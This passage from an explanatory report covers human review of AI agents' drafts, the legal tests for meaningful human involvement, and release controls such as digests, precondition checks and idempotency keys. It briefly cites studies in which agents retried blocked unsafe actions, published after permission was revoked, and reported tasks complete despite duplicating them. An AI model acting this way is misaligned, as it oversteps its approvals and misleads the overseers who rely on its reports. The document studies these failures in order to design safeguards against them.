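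Reviewers may also find more errors when they have less to read. In Vercel's before-and-after figures, reviewers raised security concerns more often on high-risk changes once low-risk ones could skip review.

### Plausible remedies

**Smaller drafts.** *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents and found that rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. This suggests that reviewers struggle with long, complicated drafts, but not that splitting a draft would help them find its errors. The rounding fix should at least be in a separate pull request from forty renamed functions. But adding a replacement firewall rule and removing the old one should stay in the same draft, because a reviewer who sees only one of the changes can't judge their order.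 Splitting drafts also lengthens the queue, so the shop should measure its review workload in reading time as well as number of drafts.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. The shop could send any draft that took many attempts to its most experienced reviewer. Nobody has tested whether that reviewer would find the fault.

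A checklist should ask for facts that the reviewer has to look up. "Enter the amount of the second payment" makes the reviewer open the payment record, and the system can compare the answer with the draft, whereas a box marked "I have checked the refund amount" is easy to tick without looking. Each list should also ask what is missing. At Optus, the question "Where does traffic go while this firewall is isolated?" might have exposed the step that all three reviewers missed. Three or four such questions for each type of draft are probably enough, since a long list encourages people to rush.

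**Planted errors.** The shop can insert drafts with known faults into the queue and count how many its reviewers reject. Airport security does the same by showing screeners images of weapons in harmless bags. If 2% of the drafts are planted, a reviewer who checks eight drafts a day sees one about every six working days, which may also keep them alert.

At 80 reviews a day, it takes 25 working days to collect results from 40 planted drafts. If reviewers catch 20 of the 40, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%. If they catch five of only ten, the interval is 24% to 76%, which is too wide to compare two ways of reviewing. Forty reviews of 20 minutes each, at $90 an hour, cost the shop $1,200.

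The release service must block every planted draft, even an approved one. The shop should use invented customers in these drafts, tell reviewers that it plants errors, and show them what they missed as soon as they decide. It should not use the results to punish individuals, because four planted drafts per person are too few to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

**Daily limits.** The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people need breaks, but no study here shows how many drafts a person can review well in a day. A reasonable starting limit is eight 20-minute reviews, or two hours and forty minutes. The shop can then compare how many planted errors people catch early and late in their sessions. Drafts beyond the limit must wait or go to someone else, and the system must never release them unreviewed because reviewers have reached their limit. The shop can also stop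 agents from starting new low-priority work once 80 drafts are waiting.

### Measuring whether the review works

In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organisations track no measures of code review. More said theirs track AI token usage (30%) than defects that reach production (22%). All the common measures are useful but can mislead.

| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
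|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a human comment | Whether people take part visibly | It counts "LGTM" and orders to the agent, and misses silent reading |
| Approvals without comment | Whether people may be approving on trust | A sound draft may need no comment, and people can add empty ones |
| Time to approval | Whether drafts are waiting too long | Better tools and careless reading both shorten it |
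| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers are willing to refuse | It includes duplicates and abandoned work |
| Reverts and later fixes | Whether faults got past the review | It misses slow or unnoticed faults, and a steady rate can hide a growing number |
| Planted errors caught | How many known faults reviewers find | The planted faults may be easier than real ones |

Managers are most tempted to target time to approval because they can see it improve within days. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten it by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by approving more changes automatically, and that a dashboard shows the same improvement either way. The company should therefore never report approval time without a measure of the errors that get through. It should also measure waiting and reading time separately, since a shorter wait is almost always good but less time spent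 reading may not be.

More review comments don't necessarily mean a better result. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a later fix, probably because difficult changes draw more comments and contain more faults. Comparing reviewers by how much they write, or by how many of their approvals later fail, would penalize reviewers who take the hardest drafts.

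The shop can estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss by having two people review the same sample independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 errors are found by both. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first catches about 60% of errors. If the first reviewer's 12 errors are 60% of the total, the sample contains about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so they missed about 4.

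This method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to notice the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. The method also misses any mistake that neither person would recognise, such as a rounding rule that everyone at the shop has misunderstood. Planting old mistakes that reached customers partly addresses this, because a reviewer has already missed them once.

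## When a human approval meets the legal standard

Careless approval of a machine's draft can be a legal problem as well as a quality problem when the draft is an important decision about a person. European, British and Californian law give people extra rights when a machine makes such a decision. If a person approves the draft without examining it, the decision may still legally count as the machine's.

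These rules don't cover most code changes and routine emails. The rounding fix isn't a decision about any particular person, and an email about a parcel's arrival has no serious effect on the customer. Refusing an $80 refund is harder to classify, because the sum is small but the customer may have a legal right to it.

Suppose the shop starts lending customers money for large purchases. An agent reads each application, judges whether the applicant is likely to repay, and drafts an offer or a refusal. A clerk approves each draft before it goes out. Refusing a loan is serious enough for the rules to apply, so the legal position depends mainly on what the clerk does.

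### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers a decision about a person only if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example.

A company may make such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

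- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health and other sensitive data. Applicants are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

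The contract exception applies only when the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Automated refusals may be convenient for the shop, but it would struggle to show that they are necessary if its staff could read the applications. The proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to let companies use this exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

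SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself a decision under Article 22, because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding.

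The court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In the shop's case, the agent's draft resembles the score and the clerk resembles the bank. A regulator could therefore argue that the draft is already the decision if the clerk nearly always follows it. This goes beyond what the court decided, in several ways:

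- The case involved two separate companies. The shop runs the agent and employs the clerk, so it can explain the whole decision and the gap that worried the court need not arise.
- The court did not examine how bank staff used the scores, or how thorough their review would have to be for the bank's decision to count as human.
- The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A clerk who reads every file and agrees with 99% of the drafts isn't relying on them in the same way as one who reads only the drafts.

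If the clerk approves refusals without reading them, the refusals rest solely on automated processing in the ordinary sense of Article 22, even though a person clicked the button. This conclusion doesn't depend on the SCHUFA ruling.

The judgment matters more when the clerk reads the file but gives the draft a lot of weight. The refusal could still count as automated if the judgment is read broadly, but on a narrow reading, real review by the shop's own staff takes it outside Article 22. For decisions made within one company, the narrow reading seems more likely to be right, because the broad one leaves the word "solely" little meaning. But if the shop buys its recommendations from an outside credit agency, its position is much closer to the bank's.

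### What regulators expect of the reviewer

EU regulators' guidelines on automated decisions require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Regulators apply a similar standard when someone challenges an automated decision. An early post by the ICO quotes the EDPB's requirement that the reviewer in these cases have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

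The most detailed current account is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft interpretation of British law on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the draft, the reviewer should have discretion to alter the result and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer should also take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

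A reviewer's formal authority to override the system isn't enough if using it is difficult. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier view that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If the shop's clerk can approve a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature to reverse it, the process encourages the clerk to agree.

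Masking can't hide everything from a reviewer, because someone deciding on a loan has to see the income and debts that the decision depends on.

The clerk must review the decision before the shop applies it to the applicant, while the clerk can still change it. If the agent has already marked the application as refused in the lending system, a clerk who approves the letter is only approving the announcement of that refusal. The clerk also needs enough time to read the file. The ICO's draft sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer can't take account of data that they had no time to read.

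These criteria apply to every decision. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Sampling may be enough for parcel emails, but checking a sample of automated loan refusals doesn't make the rest human decisions.

Approving the software isn't enough either, because the ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement in its later decisions. An engineer who reviews a pull request that changes how the agent scores applicants does so before anyone has applied. The rules can therefore apply to refusals that result from the change, even if they don't apply to the change itself.

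### The British rules

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026).

A significant decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can also make regulations that define which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

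UK law differs from EU law more in its consequences than in its definition. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can usually automate refusals if it has a lawful basis for using the data, tells applicants about the decisions, and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

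Sensitive data remains an exception. Suppose an applicant explains that he missed two payments because he was in hospital. If the refusal depends even partly on that health information, the lender can't automate it without meeting one of the Act's narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. The Act also bars automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes the law approves in advance.

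The ICO's interpretation could change. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator also asked companies how they handle automated decisions involving agents. The answers will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

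The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The Californian rules

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law, the CCPA, took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). These rules give consumers the right to get information about a business's use of automated decision-making technology and to opt out of it. Kegler Brown lists lending, education, employment and healthcare among the areas covered.

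The CPPA's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes a three-part test for that involvement. The reviewer must meet all three parts: know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

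A lender should first check whether the CCPA covers its data. The law exempts personal information already governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. This can include much of what a loan applicant provides. The human involvement test may therefore matter more to the lender when an agent drafts rejections for job applicants than when it drafts them for loan applicants.

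| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | CCPA regulations on automated decisions |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the reviewer needs | Authority, competence and all relevant data | Similar, with a review of each decision before it applies (draft guidance) | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of relevant information, and authority |
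| If the review falls short | The company needs an exception and must provide safeguards | The company may usually proceed with safeguards | Consumers gain rights to information and to opt out, subject to exceptions |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of the system behind it. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

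Article 14 also addresses over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. The system must enable its overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, especially when they use its recommendations to make decisions. The shop's clerk does exactly that, but the duty is modest. A provider might try to meet it with training and an on-screen warning, although a tired clerk who knows about the tendency may still approve everything.

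Article 26 also requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the shop, "support" could mean a colleague who takes half the queue when applications double.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan for unlocking a phone. It doesn't cover loans either, so the AI Act doesn't require the shop to have two clerks check each refusal.

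The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed these duties. It is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), and is separate from the Omnibus proposal on data protection, which is still under negotiation. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit assessment and remote biometric identification, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

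The shop can't wait until then to fix its review, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. Meeting Article 14 of the AI Act would not guarantee that the review satisfies Article 22, since a system can have an excellent override button that the clerk never uses.

### Three hundred refusals a day

Suppose the clerk approves 300 drafted refusals a day, spends 40 seconds on each and almost never changes one. Each refusal is based on an evaluation of a person, and losing access to credit is a significant effect, so the remaining question is whether the clerk is meaningfully involved.

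At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the clerk can read about 160 words in 40 seconds. That is enough time to read a short letter, but not the application, three bank statements and credit report as well. Unless the review screen reduces this evidence to a few figures the clerk can check, the clerk is probably checking only the wording of the refusals.

Other facts could strengthen or weaken that conclusion.

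| Point to check | Evidence of real involvement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The clerk can offer the loan or order a new assessment | Only a manager can reverse a refusal |
| Competence | The clerk knows the lending rules and the agent's common mistakes | The clerk's training covered only tone and spelling |
| Information | The application and the evidence appear beside the draft | The clerk sees only the letter |
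| Time | Difficult cases get several minutes | Every case gets 40 seconds, however complicated |
| Order of events | The application stays open until the clerk decides | The system has already recorded a refusal |
| Incentives | Managers accept slow days and reversals | The clerk has a quota or must justify every reversal |

The low number of changes is harder to interpret. Suppose the clerk changed 3 of 6,000 refusals over 20 working days. The agent may have been right nearly every time. To test this, the shop can ask experienced lending staff to decide 200 of the same applications without seeing the agent's drafts. If they would have offered a loan in 8 cases, or 4%, a careful clerk should have changed about 240 of the 6,000 refusals.

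If the lending staff agreed with all 200 refusals, the clerk's record would look much better, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 90 refusals in 6,000. Agreement also wouldn't prove that the clerk took part in the decisions. The legal test concerns who made the decision, so a correct refusal can still be solely automated.

In the ICO's 2019 view, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. On the bare facts of this case, the clerk's approval would probably fail that test. It would probably also fail California's, since 40 seconds leaves little time to analyse other relevant information. No court has ruled on an arrangement quite like this one, so the conclusion isn't certain.

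If the shop lends only to adults, the system can reject a 17-year-old by applying a rule that a person set in advance. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies such a rule, as when it rejects a type of payment card that the business doesn't accept, isn't making its own decision. If 200 of the 300 refusals are of this kind, the clerk could spend the same 3 hours and 20 minutes on the other 100. That would allow two minutes for each, which is better but still short for reviewing a full application. The ICO's reading doesn't bind EU regulators, so the shop shouldn't assume that they would exclude the same cases.

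### Fixing the process

The shop can pay for a real review. If reviewing each refused application properly takes four minutes, 300 refusals a day need 20 hours of work. At $30 an hour, the daily cost rises from $100 to $600, and the shop needs several clerks instead of one.

The shop can also accept that the refusals are automated and have its staff review only those that applicants challenge. If 5% of refused applicants object, there are 15 cases a day. A trained employee who spends 20 minutes on each needs five hours, which costs $150. British law usually allows this when the refusals don't use sensitive data. In the EU, the shop would also need one of Article 22's exceptions. But an applicant who doesn't object gets no human review, even if the agent misread their income. The shop should therefore still check a sample for errors, although this won't change the legal status of the other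 refusals.

Paying a clerk to approve everything in 40 seconds is the worst of these arrangements. It costs $100 a day, catches few errors, and may lead the shop to tell applicants, wrongly, that a person made the decision.

### Records that show real involvement

The ICO's draft advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. The draft store already records what the agent read and who approved the result. For a loan refusal, the shop should add:

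- what information the review screen showed, and which documents the clerk opened before deciding
- when the clerk started and finished, and when the refusal took effect
- the clerk's decision, any change to the draft, and a short reason in the clerk's own words if no fixed rule settled the case
- the clerk's training and written authority at that time

If the log shows that nobody opened the bank statements, the clerk almost certainly didn't review what they contained. A log showing that the clerk opened them is much weaker evidence, because the clerk may not have read them. The reason also has to come from the clerk if it is to be evidence of a review. If an AI assistant fills in that field, even 300 well-written explanations don't show that the clerk reviewed anything.

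Each month, the shop should compare the share of refusals each clerk changes with the results of the blind sample, and look into large differences. It can also plant a few invented applications in which the agent has made an obvious mistake, such as reading annual income as monthly debt. The shop should keep its instructions to clerks, since a regulator may ask for them. A target of 90 refusals an hour allows 40 seconds for each, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the clerk considered every application.

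## Releasing exactly what was approved

An approval applies to one version of a draft at one moment. Before the draft takes effect, someone may change it, or the live system may change so that the approved draft is no longer safe. Suppose a shop's network engineer approves a firewall rule at 10:00 that opens port 8443, a numbered entry point on the shop's servers, for a parcel-tracking service. By the time the shop releases the rule at 15:30, someone may have added a second port to it, or a colleague may have moved an admin page onto port 8443.

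Both failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other 5, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that had been rewritten.

### When the draft changes

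Tying the approval to the draft's digest prevents the release of a draft that changed after it was approved. The approval record then shows that the engineer approved the draft with digest 9f3c, not just draft 731. Just before release, the release service computes the digest of what it is about to release and refuses if it doesn't match the approved one. Any edit therefore invalidates the approval, even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

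*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind that also lets a reviewer correct a draft while approving it. The record holds digests of the original, the correction and the result, and only the result can be released. The researchers tested the design on 271,035 records of past reviews and edits, not in live use. The test shows that a system can build records with these digests, but not how many errors those records would prevent.

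Agent toolkits often tie approvals to actions more loosely. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list, and that OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to one action and a fingerprint of its details, which is much closer to what the shop needs.

For a pull request, Git already supplies the digest, because each commit's identifier depends on its content. GitHub can cancel approvals when new commits arrive, but a command to "merge pull request 212" still merges whatever the branch contains when the command runs. GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* describes a safer command that names the expected commit and fails if the latest commit is different. It notes that GitHub offers the same option.

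The merge itself can also introduce changes. GitHub used to accept a merge that a user had prepared on their own computer, even if it contained unreviewed edits. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that the result must match the merge GitHub would have made.

On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which can merge pull requests in groups, made some merges undo earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories and could not safely repair every repository automatically. The shop should therefore compare what a merge changed with what the approver saw, and raise an alarm if they differ.

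For an email, the digest should cover the text, the reply address and every recipient, including hidden ones. Suppose someone approves the reply to the customer who paid twice, and a colleague then copies in the delivery company. The text is the same, but releasing the email would send payment details to outsiders. The members of a group address can also change while the address stays the same, so the shop can replace the group address with individual addresses before approval.

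For a configuration edit, the digest should come from the saved plan, not from the files that produced it. The same files can produce a different plan an hour later if the live system has changed. A release process that makes a fresh plan after approval would then carry out actions nobody reviewed.

### When the world changes

A matching digest proves that the draft hasn't changed, but not that it is still right. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents ShiftGuard, a test for comparing ways to check whether a draft is still right. The test covers sixteen operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access.

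In one example, an agent tries to promote a data snapshot, a saved copy of some data, to official use. The agent reads the snapshot's record at version 17. The record shows that the snapshot has passed validation, has not yet been promoted and is allowed by policy to be promoted. Something changes before the promotion takes effect. The table shows how three checks respond, and its last row gives their results across all sixteen operations.

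| Change before the promotion | Has anything changed? | Has this record changed? | Do the preconditions still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another program writes a monitoring note, and the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
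| Share of harmless changes blocked | 100% | 80% | 0% |

All three checks stopped every unsafe write in the cases they were designed for. The 80% reflects the test's design, in which four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself, so it is not an estimate of how often harmless changes would hold up ordinary work.

The precondition check can catch only the hazards that its list of preconditions covers. The researchers added five hazards that were not on the list, and it missed all five. The other two checks each stopped three of the five, because those three also changed the record's version. All three checks missed the remaining two hazards, in which the important fact was stored outside the record. In one of these, another program had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.

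Adding the missing fact to the list stopped the deletion if the other program had already saved its reference to the file, but not if that program was saving it at the same moment. The deletion was safe in all 100 overlapping trials only when both programs had to take the same lock first. The shop's admin page poses a similar danger, because the directory of services records who uses port 8443 and the firewall does not. The directory should block any reassignment of the port while a release is under way.

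The version number in a check must come from the system's own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the system supplied it. For example, a model that read version 17 might write 18. If a failed validation had just moved the record to 18, the numbers would match and the promotion would go ahead. One small model, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. Larger models may copy it more reliably, but the draft store can record it with almost no overhead.

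The check and the write also have to happen in a single operation. In the same tests, when the change fell between the two steps, a program that checked first and wrote afterwards had 45.5% unsafe writes, no better than a program with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the figure was at most 0.2%, because the gap between the steps is normally tiny.

A tiny gap between a check and the action that follows can suddenly become a long one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the company's outage of October 2025 to such a delay. A program that updated the network addresses of a database service checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was then unusually delayed, and another program applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The first program overwrote that plan with its old one, which a clean-up process then deleted, leaving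 the service with no addresses. New connections to the database failed for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

ShiftGuard studied changes that happen while an agent is planning. The agents in its timed tests paused for no more than 0.3 seconds, so applying its results to hours of human review is an inference, although a longer wait gives more time for both harmful and harmless changes. If colleagues make harmless edits to the firewall at random, once every four hours on average, there is an 86% chance of at least one edit while a proposed rule waits eight hours for review. A check on the whole record would needlessly send most such drafts back to the reviewer.

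For routine drafts, the shop can rely on preconditions. For high-risk drafts, it can also compare versions and, if only the version has changed, show the approver the difference and ask for a quick confirmation. This would catch some hazards that nobody thought to list.

Many live systems offer only a check on the whole record. AWS, for example, issues a token with each copy of a firewall's rule group and rejects an update if the group has changed since then. The release service can still use preconditions:

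1. Read the current rules and their token.
2. Check the preconditions against those rules.
3. Add the approved rule and write the result with the same token.
4. If the firewall rejects the token, start again.

The token is optional for some firewall settings, and omitting it makes the change unconditional, according to AWS's *updateToken*. The release service should always send it. The shop should also check which firewalls share a rule group, since AWS applies an edit to every policy that uses the group, and someone may have added such a policy since the approval.

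When a check blocks a release, the explanation affects what the agent does next. In ShiftGuard, agents tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which precondition had failed and what the current value was. At the shop, a clear message would save reviewers from reading the same bad draft twice.

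### Expired and withdrawn approvals

An approver may withdraw consent while the live system stays the same, so the release service must check the approval as well as the preconditions. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed a bug and published the result after the owner had silently revoked permission. When the publishing service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, the three strongest models published all 12 of their fixes. When it also checked the permission, none went to the forbidden destination.

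A draft's expiry date also limits how long its approval lasts, which matters because no list of preconditions is complete. If something important that isn't on the list changes once every 30 days on average, a draft released one day after approval has about a 3% chance of being affected, and one released after three days has almost a 10% chance.

The approval rules may change before release. Bindschaedler and colleagues judge an approval by the rules in force when the process began, whereas Santos-Grueiro counts it as a failure if an approval remains valid after the policy is tightened. The stricter approach is safer for drafts that wait hours or days. If the shop starts requiring two approvers for firewall rules at noon, a firewall rule that one person approved that morning should wait for a second approval.

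If the approvals and the live system are in separate places, one can change while the release service is checking the other. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permit that covers one exact action and expires quickly. The live system uses up the permit as part of the write. A permit that expires after a minute limits how long the action can still go ahead once its approval is withdrawn.

*AID-Guard* (2026) and *Matoi* (2026), two designs for controlling agents' actions, acknowledge that revoking permission locally can't recall a request already sent. If an approver tries to withdraw approval after that point, the review screen should say "too late to stop" rather than "cancelled", so that the approver knows to start repairing the damage.

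### Releasing a draft only once

A timeout means only that the release service has received no answer. The request may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this uncertainty in 25,930 simulated tasks, including sending emails and charging customers.

The strongest models usually checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases when it had worked and only the response was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. For example, an agent would look for the first email, find nothing, and send a second one just before the first arrived. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the work.

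The best protection against duplicates is an idempotency key like those in Cordon's outbox, provided that the receiving system recognises it and the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. For requests still on their way, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused duplicates, and so did both retries that used a new key.

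Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, so every retry of the same approval carries the same key. If one approval covers twenty servers, each key should also include its server's name, or a system that handles all twenty might treat the second server's change as a repeat of the first.

Some mail services don't accept keys, and a search of the Sent Items folder misses a message still on its way. Waiting before the search helps only if the shop knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly one action in 84% of tasks, while keys and an automatic safeguard did so in 94% with almost no waiting. Without keys, the shop has to decide which mistake is worse. It can resend a delivery notice, since a second copy does little harm, but a person should look into a refund that may have gone through.

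The release service should record each attempt before it contacts the live system. If it crashes before recording the result, the log will contain an attempt without a result. The service should then make no further changes to the same target until someone has checked what happened.

### When only part of a release succeeds

Suppose one draft combines an entry in the shop's accounts, an $80 refund and an email to the customer. If each of these three steps fails once in 200 attempts, about 1% of releases will stop after completing only one or two of them.

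Sun and colleagues propose that the effects of such a task should become visible only if every step succeeds, and that the system should otherwise reverse or compensate for them. The order of the steps matters because an outside payment company can't usually hide a refund until an email has gone out. The shop should first record the refund in its accounts as pending, then issue it, and send the email last. If the refund fails, staff can delete the entry, and the customer won't have received an email promising the money. If only the email fails, the release service should still get it sent rather than take the money back.

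The approver should see all three steps in order, and the digest should cover the whole list. Otherwise, the shop could release an approved email without the refund it describes.

### Gradual release, delay and rollback

A gradual release limits the damage from an error that everyone missed. Since its outage, Cloudflare has used a system called Snapstone to release configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software.

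Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a fault. If a bad firewall rule blocks one connection in 1,000 and the first server handles 500 connections during its trial, the fault has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once. It takes about 3,000 connections to raise that to 95%. The release service should also check the preconditions again before each stage, because they can change during a rollout that lasts two hours.

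For emails, a short delay before sending partly serves the same purpose. The release service must make its final checks at the end of the delay, since the customer may have written again in the meantime.

Rollback needs as much planning as release. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability". If an approved firewall rule turns out to be faulty, restoring yesterday's complete settings would remove it, but also any rule a colleague has added since. Removing only the approved change is usually safer. The approver should see this reversal in the original draft, so that nobody has to write and approve it during an outage.

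Some firewall mistakes also lock out the people who would fix them. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how an operator can guard against this by applying new settings provisionally to one of the company's network devices. The device restores the previous settings unless it receives a confirmation within a set time, ten minutes by default. Nobody else should edit the device during that time, because restoring the old settings could erase their work.

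The shop needs a correction plan for actions that can't be undone. If an email with payment details reaches the wrong person, someone should ask the recipient to delete it, tell the customer if necessary, and pass the case to whoever handles data breaches. A correction email is a new draft and needs its own approval. The shop should also use its source records to find other approved drafts that rely on the same mistaken fact and withdraw them before they go out.

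### Releasing the firewall edit

Suppose draft 731 lets a delivery company reach the parcel-tracking service through port 8443 on the shop's twenty servers, each of which has its own firewall. The release service proceeds as follows:

1. It locks the draft, so that no second copy of the service can release it.
2. It computes the draft's digest and compares it with the approved one.
3. It confirms that the approval is still valid under the current rules and that the approver has not withdrawn it.
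4. It asks the service directory to reserve port 8443 for the tracking service, and stops if another program already uses the port.
5. It reads and saves the first server's firewall settings, and confirms that they contain no other rule for that port.
6. It records the attempt in the log.
7. It adds the rule on the condition that the settings are still at the version it has just read. The change reverses itself after ten minutes without confirmation.
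8. It tests that the delivery company can connect, that a stranger can't, and that ordinary traffic continues. If all three tests pass, it confirms the change.
9. It repeats steps 3 to 8 for the next four servers and then for the other fifteen.
10. It reads the rule back from all twenty servers, marks the draft as released and frees the port reservation.

If a check fails before any server has changed, the service stops and reports which check failed. If a later check or test fails, the service also removes the rule from the servers that already have it.

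The condition in step 7 also prevents duplicates. If the first request times out but still succeeds, the settings will have a new version, so the firewall rejects a retry that specifies the old one. The service then rereads the settings and finds the rule already there.

The log entry should let someone who was not there reconstruct the release.

| Field | Entry for draft 731 |
|---|---|
| Digests | 9f3c at approval and 9f3c at release |
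| Approval | By the network engineer at 10:00, valid until 17:00, under version 6 of the approval rules |
| Preconditions | Port 8443 reserved for parcel tracking; no other rule for the port; checked before each stage |
| Settings on server 1 | Version 57 when drafted, 58 before release and 59 after; a colleague's block on an abusive address accounts for version 58 |
| Attempts on server 1 | Request at 15:31 timed out; firewall refused the retry at 15:32 because the first had worked |
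| Tests | Delivery company connected; outside address refused; ordinary traffic unchanged |
| Stages | Server 1 confirmed at 15:40, servers 2 to 5 at 16:05 and servers 6 to 20 at 16:30 |
| Result | Released at 16:34, with the same rule on all twenty servers |
| Reversal | Remove this rule only; earlier settings saved for each server |
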